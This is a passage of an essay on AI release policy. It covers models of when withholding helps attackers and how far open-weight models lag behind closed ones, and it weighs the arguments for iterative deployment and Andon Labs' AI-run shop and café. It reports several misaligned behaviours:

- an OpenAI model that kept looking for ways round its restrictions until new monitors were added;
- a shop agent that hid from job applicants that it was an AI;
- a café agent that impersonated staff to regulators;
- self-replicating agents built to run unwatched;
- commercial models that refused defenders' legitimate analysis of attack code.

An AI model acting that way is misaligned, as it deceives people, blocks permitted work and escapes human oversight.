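If the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that the waits follow an *exponential distribution*, so a group still waiting has the same chance of finding a substitute in the next week however long it has waited. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λt). If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up, so theft at 0.3 a year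 and a rival's release at 0.6 a year give a combined rate of 0.9 a year.

The paper's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Commey chose these numbers as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

Under Commey's Proposition 1, withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey measures access in discounted time, so a year with the capability now counts for more than a year with it later. With a discount rate ρ, a group that finds substitutes at rate λ has total access of λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), which increases with λ. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, the adversaries' advantage is equivalent to about two months of immediate access. The proposition is close to a truism, and Commey calls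 his analytic results elementary. But it shows that withholding a model may leave defenders without the capability for longer than the attackers they worry about, which matters because people often justify withholding as a way to "buy time" for defenders.

### What release adds for each group

Proposition 2 looks at a particular date. If the laboratory releases the model, everyone has it. If not, a group would have found a substitute by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Release therefore adds q·e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. With the baseline rates and the same *q* for everyone, release adds the following:

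| Time after release | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunistic adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79q | 0.84q | nearly q |
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q | nearly q |
| 3 years | 0.06q | 0.12q | nearly q |

After a year, release has helped defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries than of the defenders would have had the capability by then anyway. It has helped opportunists most, because they would have had no substitute. Suppose a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands. On the one-year figures, release then does more good than harm only if a unit in opportunists' hands does less than about a ninth as much harm as one in sophisticated adversaries' hands, before counting any harm from being unable to undo the release.

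Release can help sophisticated adversaries more than defenders. In the paper's full baseline, the model is somewhat more useful for attack, with a *q* of 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Release adds more to the adversaries for about the first seven months and more to the defenders after that. Commey also gives an example in which defenders are quicker, with a rate of 1.5 compared with 0.2 for adversaries. In that example, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders after a year.

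The case for release is simplest when a hostile state already has an adequate substitute. Withholding another model cannot remove that capability, but it may deny defenders a tool against it. Even then, Commey finds that control can be justified if the misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose. The fact that a state has a model is little evidence of what would happen if every petty criminal had it.

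### When release does better than control

In Proposition 3, Commey works out how quickly sophisticated adversaries must find substitutes before open release does better than controlled access. He uses a simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to the adversaries' capability and falls in proportion to the defenders'. Let *H* be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with immediate and permanent access. Under control they still do part of this harm, because they eventually find a substitute, so release adds H·ρ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which they find substitutes and ρ is the discount rate. The added harm shrinks as λ grows.

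Let *N* be everything else that release gains over control, including better defence and wider benefits, minus opportunistic misuse and the cost of irreversibility. Release is better when *N* exceeds the added harm. Commey's threshold, slightly rearranged, is

λ* = ρ(H − N)/N.

If *N* is half of *H*, the threshold at the baseline discount rate is 0.35 a year, so release is better only if adversaries would find a substitute within just under three years on average. If *N* is a tenth of *H*, the threshold rises to 3.15 a year, or an average wait of about four months. If *N* is zero or negative, release is never better, however quickly adversaries would find a substitute. If *N* is larger than *H*, release is better even if they would never find one.

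Evidence that dangerous people will soon have the capability anyway reduces one harm of release, and at most removes it, but it is not a reason for release. Anyone who uses the inevitability argument to support release therefore still has to show that *N* is positive.

Proposition 4 concerns one possible source of that gain. Independent maintainers look after different programs, languages and organisations, so a thousand of them may protect things that one large security team would never examine. The threshold falls as each additional participant provides more protection, as long as open release gives defenders more effective reach than controlled access does, after allowing for safeguard friction and delay. In the baseline, Commey assumes that controlled access has 18% of the defensive reach of open release, which easily meets this condition. The condition would hold even if the two were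 equal, because defenders under controlled access must first wait for a substitute.

Commey subtracts a one-time penalty for irreversibility from the value of open release because nobody can recall copied weights. The penalty covers lasting losses that are not counted as ordinary, continuing misuse. In arbitrary units of welfare, the baseline penalty is 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without, and zero for controlled access. If the penalty with safeguards rose to about 0.73, immediate safeguarded release would score lower than controlled access. Anyone who thinks release carries even a small chance of an enormous, permanent disaster will want a much higher penalty.

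For the full comparison, Commey assumes that harm rises more steeply as adversaries' lead over defenders grows. He tests 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and records which policy does best in each.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
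| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Each policy is best under some conditions. With the other inputs at their baseline values, minimal restrictions are best when there is very little opportunistic misuse, because safeguards then hinder honest users and deter hardly anyone. Safeguarded weights are best at moderate levels of misuse. At higher levels, the defender-first window is best, although its value depends on defenders putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute (Proposition 5 in the paper). Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

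Safeguards can be worth having even though skilled users can remove them. The baseline assumption is that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%. They do not stop determined state agencies, but such agencies are a minority of those who might misuse a model.

The percentages in the table depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they do not measure how likely each policy is to be right. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of combinations when he narrows the ranges and 32.3% when he widens them. Comparisons within his main set are more informative. There, controlled access wins 25.3% of the time when adversaries are in the slowest quarter of the range and 12.9% when they are in the fastest. It wins 2.5% of the time when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter and 38.2% when it is in the highest. So in this model, what amateurs would do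 with an open release affects the result more than how soon professionals would find a substitute, though public debate concentrates on the professionals.

Estimates of what amateurs would do are very rough. The online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that open weights capable of significantly helping amateurs would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. It also argues that open-weight models can reduce larger risks from later AI systems by speeding up safety research.

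### Which assumptions carry the result

The most doubtful assumption is that the groups find substitutes independently, because a rival's open-weight release gives the capability to all of them on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the exponential distribution cannot represent such a shared shock.

A rival's release also undermines the model's assumption that controlled access holds opportunists' misuse at 4% of its open-release level for as long as the policy lasts. If another company publishes equally capable weights six months later, opportunists can download those, so control delays them by six months. The entry "nearly q" in the last column of the first table is then too high for any later date, which makes control look better than it should. However, it would be circular for every developer to justify its own release by pointing to the others' future releases.

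The model also assumes that a group has either an adequate substitute or none, and its baseline assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. When Commey allows for delays, immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first window only if defenders can use the weights effectively before sophisticated adversaries can. He considers the ranking of the policies' other benefits the most consequential structural assumption. The baseline gives open release greater benefits from privacy, competition and local control, and his tests change the size of those advantages but not the ranking.

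### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody has measured the waiting times that Commey's model requires, but researchers have measured a related delay, the time open-weight models take to match closed ones. They usually count back from an open-weight model's release to that of the first publicly available closed model with an equal score. If the open-weight model is good enough for the task in question, this delay is a rough upper limit on how long anyone able to run it had to wait.

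According to Özcan and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed models, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

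*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, using a different index. When their weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 was 130, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model on the index, but its lag had grown to 93 days because time had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On this measure, an American ban on open weights would do little to delay anyone who can download a Chinese model.

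These lags are much shorter than the average waits of more than a year in Commey's baseline. Suppose the true average wait were four months, a rate of 3 a year. Release would then add 0.78q after one month but only 0.05q after a year. The disagreement would be almost entirely about the first few months, and it would matter a great deal whether defenders could do anything useful in that time.

The result also depends on which tests researchers use. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 open models and found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be the better guide. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, calculated that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026 if the trend on one popular index continued. He did not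 believe this projection, because the average lag over 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, the lag on Raschka's index was 93 days.

OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and six smaller models under a permissive licence, which put capable reasoning models beyond the control of any American company. Commey concludes that this shortened any advantage an American laboratory could have gained by withholding a similar model. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that R1 did not match the closed reasoning models on its set of tasks, and that open models had still not caught up with o1's advance eleven months later.

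Publication dates can also make a model seem more available than it is. Commey compares five releases. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it, while the weights of Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss came out the day they were announced. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service at once and published the weights eleven days later, but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised processors. A well-funded adversary can rent those more easily than a small hospital can. Commey suggests that reviewers record when each group could use a model, as well as when the developer announced, hosted and published it.

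There is a deeper problem with using these lags to support the inevitability argument. They are measured from the day a closed model became public, so they do not show how fast others would catch up with a model that its developer had kept private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the capability existed for longer before anyone could download it.

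Releasing a model through a hosted service may help rivals copy it by training on its outputs, which is called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The suggestion remains unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If distillation explains part of the short lag, then part of what would happen "anyway" happens because the closed models were released.

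### A developer that trimmed one capability

Moonshot tried to reduce the marginal risk of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting security flaws as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of trial-and-error learning. It removed both for the open-weight version but kept ordinary programming tasks.

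Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the released version on 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 on 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

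Moonshot says in its defence that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts therefore took K3.1 Pro from above the rival to below it, which is a success by the standard of marginal risk. They achieved much less in absolute terms, because the model still succeeds four times out of five, even though it fails twice as often as it would have without them. Someone with the weights and suitable data may also be able to train some of the lost skill back in. Maier adds that nobody outside the company can check the comparison with closed models, because the test is Moonshot's own.

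The method is still promising because it lets a developer publish a strong general model that is weaker at one dangerous skill.

### What a general lag hides about one danger

The average lag is four months, but it varies by model and by skill, so a dangerous capability may spread sooner or later than that. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, resembled a closed model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 at hacking. That is a lag of about six months overall and four at hacking. Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind at hacking, well above Epoch's four-month average for general ability.

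Even within hacking, how far open-weight models lag depends on the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found GLM-5.2 about four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The lag on the short tasks is smaller than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025, but the lag on the simulated attack is still within that range.

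Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both on a test of developing working attacks. A news report could support either side of the argument about withholding by accurately citing only one of these results.

A model's lag behind the frontier also doesn't show how much harm it can do, because that depends on whether the model is good enough for a particular job. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which was behind the frontier, could turn security fixes that Firefox developers had published but users had not yet received into working attacks. It did this for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

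A model's low price can make up for some lack of skill. AISI estimated that a long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. A developer that pays more attention to the best score than to the cost of a usable one could therefore underestimate what an open-weight release adds.

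AISI points out that the figures for hacking don't cover biology or other dangers. They also don't show how quickly open-weight models will match a sudden advance. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded, from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but its comparison covers progress only up to February.

An article in Lawfare accepts the view, which it attributes to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, that nobody can restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users any longer. The article is right that open-weight models are already useful to attackers. But Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that using a model as capable as Mythos requires three things: the weights, software that gives the model effective tools, and enough computing power to run it.

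Defenders need all of that too, and sometimes they cannot rely on a hosted model. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, the commercial models it tried first refused to examine real attack code. According to Commey, its staff finished the work with a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls that overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

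## What early release is said to gain

In Commey's model, even a developer whose release would add little harm needs some gain to justify it. Developers most often cite knowledge as that gain. They argue that people learn what an AI system does by using it, and that a series of modest releases lets them learn this while mistakes still do little harm. OpenAI calls this approach *iterative deployment*.

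### Learning in small steps

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing weaker systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans. The company reasoned that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so nobody can plan well for a powerful system that nobody has used. If a developer worked in secret and then released one enormously capable system, the world would have only one chance to get it right. Releasing weaker versions first would spread the risk over many attempts and give people and institutions time to see what is happening, adjust the economy and "put regulation in place".

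One argument for early release is that it helps bring about oversight, because legislators are unlikely to act until they and their voters have seen the technology.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, adds an argument based on how AI progresses. OpenAI used to think AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers could learn little about it from today's systems, and could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems, each the best available guide to the next. It concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

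But steady gains in usefulness can make models suddenly more dangerous. If an attack has 32 steps, like the simulated one that Britain's AI Security Institute uses, and a single failed step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72% of the time. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so these numbers are only an illustration of how a model that looked harmless in use could have a dangerous successor that is only slightly better at each step. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that safeguards may work on one model and fail on the next.

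OpenAI has allowed for limits on what it releases and to whom. In 2023 it promised to change its plans significantly if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. In 2025 it said that it might keep a risky model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

### What testing misses

Good evidence supports the claim that tests miss things. In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers use its models through a programming interface. Two years later, it reported that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. For example, it had worried a lot about political propaganda, but it also found people using its models to promote dubious medical products. A company's own testers would struggle to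 predict how outsiders will use a model.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers more recent evidence, from a model that could work alone for very long periods. When staff began using it, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions, because each action could look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and said that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

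The episode is a good example of learning from use, but OpenAI's own staff found the failures under close monitoring, before any customer had used the model. It therefore supports running a small trial before a large one, but is little evidence about whether the public should be in the trial. The remedy also depended on OpenAI being able to withdraw the model. Iterative deployment is therefore a much better argument for hosted access than for open weights, though people use it for both.

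Developers can learn some things from a public release that they cannot learn from a few hundred engineers using the model internally, such as how fraudsters will use it, what teachers will do about homework, and whether lonely people will come to depend on a chatbot. A developer that wants to release a model in order to learn should be able to name something of this kind and explain why a trial with a few thousand volunteers could not provide the same information.

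### GPT-2 and what OpenAI later made of it

OpenAI once released its models in much slower steps. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text, but held back the full version because it feared malicious use. Over the following months it released larger and larger versions, and finally the full one, according to *What Is Iterative Deployment?* by the software company MindStudio.

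By 2025 OpenAI was presenting its cautious release of GPT-2 as a product of its old belief that AI would advance in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, praised most of the company's statement but accused it of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way" (Fortune, 2025). Brundage, who had worked on the release, thought it was an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one.

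Brundage's description fits the facts better. Outsiders could study a small version of GPT-2 before OpenAI published a larger one, which is what iterative deployment is supposed to allow. Releasing in stages also mattered more than it would have for a hosted model, because OpenAI was publishing the weights.

The full GPT-2 model did no obvious damage, but that is only weak evidence that caution is silly, though people sometimes treat it as proof. If the model had had a one-in-twenty chance of doing serious harm, waiting would have looked pointless nineteen times out of twenty. It might still have been right, because GPT-2 had few practical uses in 2019 and waiting therefore delayed little of value. Mowshowitz worries that people who remember only that OpenAI looked foolish, without working out why the decision was a mistake, will draw a dangerous lesson from it.

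### Whether society gets time to adapt

OpenAI's argument seems to call for a slower schedule than the one it followed. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander wrote that a developer that really wanted society to adjust gradually would wait after each release until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from the system. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 a few months after that. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them.

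OpenAI compares frequent releases with years of secret work followed by one huge release. Frequent releases look better than that, but a slower series of releases would be better still, for the reasons OpenAI gives.

Alexander also argued that releases can reduce the time they are meant to provide. A popular product attracts money and researchers, which speeds the development of more dangerous systems. He noted that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had recently moved from about 2043 to 2031. If the new forecast was right, people would have eight years instead of twenty to learn how to control such systems. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, and many companies besides OpenAI were advancing AI. Still, if each release speeds up the next, society may have less time to act on the additional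 warnings that releases provide.

He then tried to construct the best reasons for hurrying anyway:

- A year spent studying a nearly dangerous system may be worth more than a year spent studying a chatbot. On this view careful developers should stay ahead for now and spend their lead on a pause later.
- Fast progress now may use up the easy improvements in software. Later progress would then depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide.
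- A frightening but limited accident might push governments to act, and it would help if this happened years before the truly dangerous systems arrived.

Alexander doubted all of this. He argued that OpenAI's lead had never lasted, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months. The safety researchers he spoke to already had more to study than they could manage. He also argued that the plan would work only if companies that had hurried for years showed restraint when they had the most to lose by it.

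Later events support Alexander's point about the lead. If open-weight models are about four months behind, a careful company cannot pause for years and stay in front. The evidence on restraint is more mixed. OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But those delays lasted weeks, and Alexander's hypothetical developer needs a lead of about two years.

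A lesson from early release helps only if someone can act on it before the next system arrives. A developer that hosts its model can act within hours, but governments are far slower. California's SB 53, for example, became law nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. If the relevant capability doubled every six months, a rule that took three years to pass would apply to systems 64 times as capable as the ones that prompted it. Mowshowitz argues more generally that when something grows exponentially, people who wait for visible harm before responding will respond too late.

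The lessons of a release also have to reach someone with the power to act on them. Officials may learn that a system is dangerous but have no authority to restrict it. A defender of early release can answer that this knowledge moves legislatures to grant the authority, and that may be true. This works best when the first harms are small and obvious, and people may learn nothing from slow or hidden harms until much later.

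### OpenAI's position in late 2026

OpenAI still defends iterative deployment, but it now takes more of the early steps inside the company. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company contains the model in an isolated environment. When staff start using it, the company tests the model's alignment and watches it closely. Once outsiders have access, the company shifts its focus to preventing misuse and misalignment at scale.

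The company also wants more evidence before anyone uses a model at all. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The documentation would be based on the *safety case*, a detailed argument from evidence used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make one as rigorous for AI. This approach is more cautious than the optimistic one of 2023, when deployment was the main way to find out what a system would do.

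On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore quotes Altman as saying the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases "and as human capabilities grow". This is closer to Alexander's schedule than anything in the 2023 statement, because it makes further progress depend on people keeping up. However, it limits how capable a model can be, not when it can be released. Somebody also has to judge when people have caught up, and if OpenAI does, it will be deciding when its own next product may go ahead. OpenAI has separately said it will press for international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

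### Benefits lost by delay

Even if nobody learns anything from early release, delay deprives people of whatever the system would have done for them. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most ambitious version of this argument. The philosopher compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that it is often worth accepting even a high chance of catastrophe. One reply is that this leaves out future generations, who would lose very little from a ten-year delay but everything in a catastrophe. Another is that, under many of Bostrom's own assumptions, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which supports fast development but not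 fast release. His argument also applies poorly to an ordinary new model. If a slightly weaker rival is already on sale, a delay deprives both users and criminals of only the difference between the two.

### A shop and a café under AI management

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup with about ten employees, has gone further than most in trying to learn by building first. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and a café in Stockholm, and put an AI agent in charge of each, Luna at the shop and Mona at the café. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, the founders said they did not want to build a chain of such shops. "We believe this future is coming regardless", they said, and they would rather be the first to run one while monitoring every interaction and measuring how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold. AFP's *Can AI chatbot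 Mona run a coffee shop?* quotes Hanna Petersson, a member of the technical team, as saying the company wanted to identify the ethical questions before AI employers become a reality.

This is the inevitability argument on a small scale, with learning as the benefit of going first. Ball's prediction of agents without owners is much bolder, because Andon's agents have an owner that holds the leases and can switch them off.

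Andon signed a three-year lease for the shop and told the agent to make a profit. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* says the agent chose the products, designed the branding, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the agent also sets prices and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice, says the agent makes most decisions without people but turns to "the Board" when stuck.

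In Stockholm, Andon gave an AI agent a lease, some starting capital and the same kind of instruction. Euronews (2026) reports that the agent, which runs on Google's Gemini, secured permits, designed the café's menu, found suppliers and recruited baristas. A screen in the café shows its live revenue and bank balance, and customers can pick up a phone to talk to the agent.

The agents choose the workers, but Andon formally employs those at the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", the company said in its launch announcement, adding "For now." In the rest of the passage, which blooloop quotes, Andon predicts that people will not be able to stay in the loop as this work continues, and that such guarantees will become "intractable". In August 2026, Pirate Wires reported that the shop's agent had fired someone for the first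 time. Andon's promise matters most when a worker is dismissed, and the company keeps it only if a person there reviews the decision.

### What the agents did

The most worrying result at the shop was that Luna deliberately did not tell job applicants it was an AI unless they asked. RetailWire quotes its reason: the information would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". Luna did most of the talking in the interviews, which lasted five to fifteen minutes, and offered jobs to about half of the applicants.

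It also made ordinary mistakes, such as scheduling nobody to work on opening day. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reporter who visited later that month found no price tags, two boxes of an imitation Connect Four, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and a great many candles.

The café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When staff told it they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, along with 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. More seriously, the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

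The café took 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, in its first two weeks. AP (2026) later put its sales since opening at more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of its starting money. Either figure is weak evidence of whether an AI can run a business, since some customers came only to see one try. The post in the shop agent's voice concedes that this was also true of the shop, and adds that curiosity will not sustain a three-year lease. Andon also had no human manager running a similar shop for comparison, and people opening their first shop make mistakes such as ordering too many candles too.

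A closed test could have revealed most of these failures. Andon had already run a nearly closed one with Anthropic, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, consisting of a little refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, and there too it bought odd things and lost money. Researchers could have tested the agent's honesty by having volunteers play the job applicants. They could have learned about the eggs by using a list of the kitchen equipment and a pretend supplier.

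They could not easily have simulated how people live with an AI manager over several months. One part-time worker at the shop told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". Few people would have predicted that from a test of the agent's competence. People who debate AI managers in public tend to imagine constant surveillance, but this worker had the opposite experience. He is one worker at one shop, and his real employer had promised to look after him, so his experience may not carry over to a company that uses an AI manager to save money.

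The public setting also showed which institutions would deal with an agent. The café's agent applied for an outdoor seating permit through a Swedish police website that did not require BankID, the country's usual electronic ID. Perhaps nobody would have thought to check for this otherwise, although anyone could have learned it by reading the website.

### People who never agreed to take part

The permit application led to the strongest objection to Andon's method. The agent had attached a sketch of the seating, drawn without having seen the street outside the café, and the police sent it back for revision. The agent also repeatedly emailed suppliers with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change mistaken orders. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes these episodes from Andon's own account, had enjoyed the stories about eggs and napkins, but thought the experiment lost its charm when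 it began to waste the time of people who had not opted into it. Willison (2026) called this unethical and proposed that a human operator approve any outgoing action that affects other people.

Andon's staff chose to work there, and its customers chose to walk in. A police officer who processes permits has no such choice, and the public pays for the officer's time. Suppliers have some choice, because they can refuse a customer, but only if they know what kind of customer they have.

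Andon's general outlook suggests it might answer that an experiment in which a person approves every email would study the wrong situation if companies will eventually let agents act without approval. *Andon Labs*, the company's page at Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed it, says that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". Co-founder Lukas Petersson had earlier argued, though not with certainty, that slowing AI down also has a downside. He was writing in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* about why people who care about safety should start companies.

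But Willison's proposal would lose less information than this suggests, because the mistake is already in the draft. If an Andon employee had read the permit application and stopped it, the company would still have known that its agent invents sketches of streets. Sending it revealed only how the police would respond. To study such responses, Andon could have asked officials for permission, or paid some suppliers to deal with the agent and keep notes. People who know they are in an experiment may behave differently, which is a real drawback, but researchers in other fields routinely accept it.

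A better defence is that every new business wastes some of other people's time. An inexperienced café owner may send a bad sketch to the police or cancel an order in a panic, and nobody thinks the owner needed the supplier's consent. On that view, Andon's agent was just a bad customer. The comparison works for a single café but less well once many companies run such agents, because an agent can send a thousand confused emails for almost nothing, while each recipient still has to read them. Andon also expected its agents to fail and wanted to study the failures, so the people who dealt with them were more like unpaid research subjects than a beginner's suppliers.

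The same objection applies to iterative deployment in general. People who sign up for a chatbot accept some risk in return for its help, but many of the lessons come from people who never signed up, such as teachers who have to mark machine-written essays and pensioners who get more convincing scam emails. This doesn't rule out early release, since almost every new technology affects people who never agreed to it. Those people usually rely on a government to weigh their interests against those of the users, which is difficult when a technology is released before the government can oversee it.

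### Agents meant to support themselves

Conway Research's Automaton, which appeared in February 2026, takes learning by building much further. It is software for running AI agents that are supposed to earn money, pay for their own computing and make copies of themselves. Each agent has a cryptocurrency wallet and stops running if it cannot pay its bills. Automaton's creator, Sigil Wen, argued for building such agents in the open, where anyone can inspect how they work. A reasonable case for this is that if someone is going to build self-supporting agents, defenders and regulators are better off seeing the code before the agents spread.

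Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the project soon after it appeared. He thought it was a mistake to lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, meaning how long an AI acts before a person reacts to what it has done. He expected this to produce a lot of worthless content if the agents were weak, and to increase the risk of an outcome that humanity could not reverse if they were powerful. Buterin accepted that AI would advance rapidly whatever anyone did but, unlike the builders, he argued that this made it unnecessary to speed up progress, and that people should put their effort into choosing its direction.

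His criticism is a problem for anyone who defends such a project as a way of learning. Iterative deployment depends on people watching a system, noticing faults quickly and correcting them before the next version. An agent that pays its own costs and starts its own copies is meant to run without anyone watching. Whoever released it may learn a great deal about what such agents do, or nothing, because no one is required to keep records or report them.

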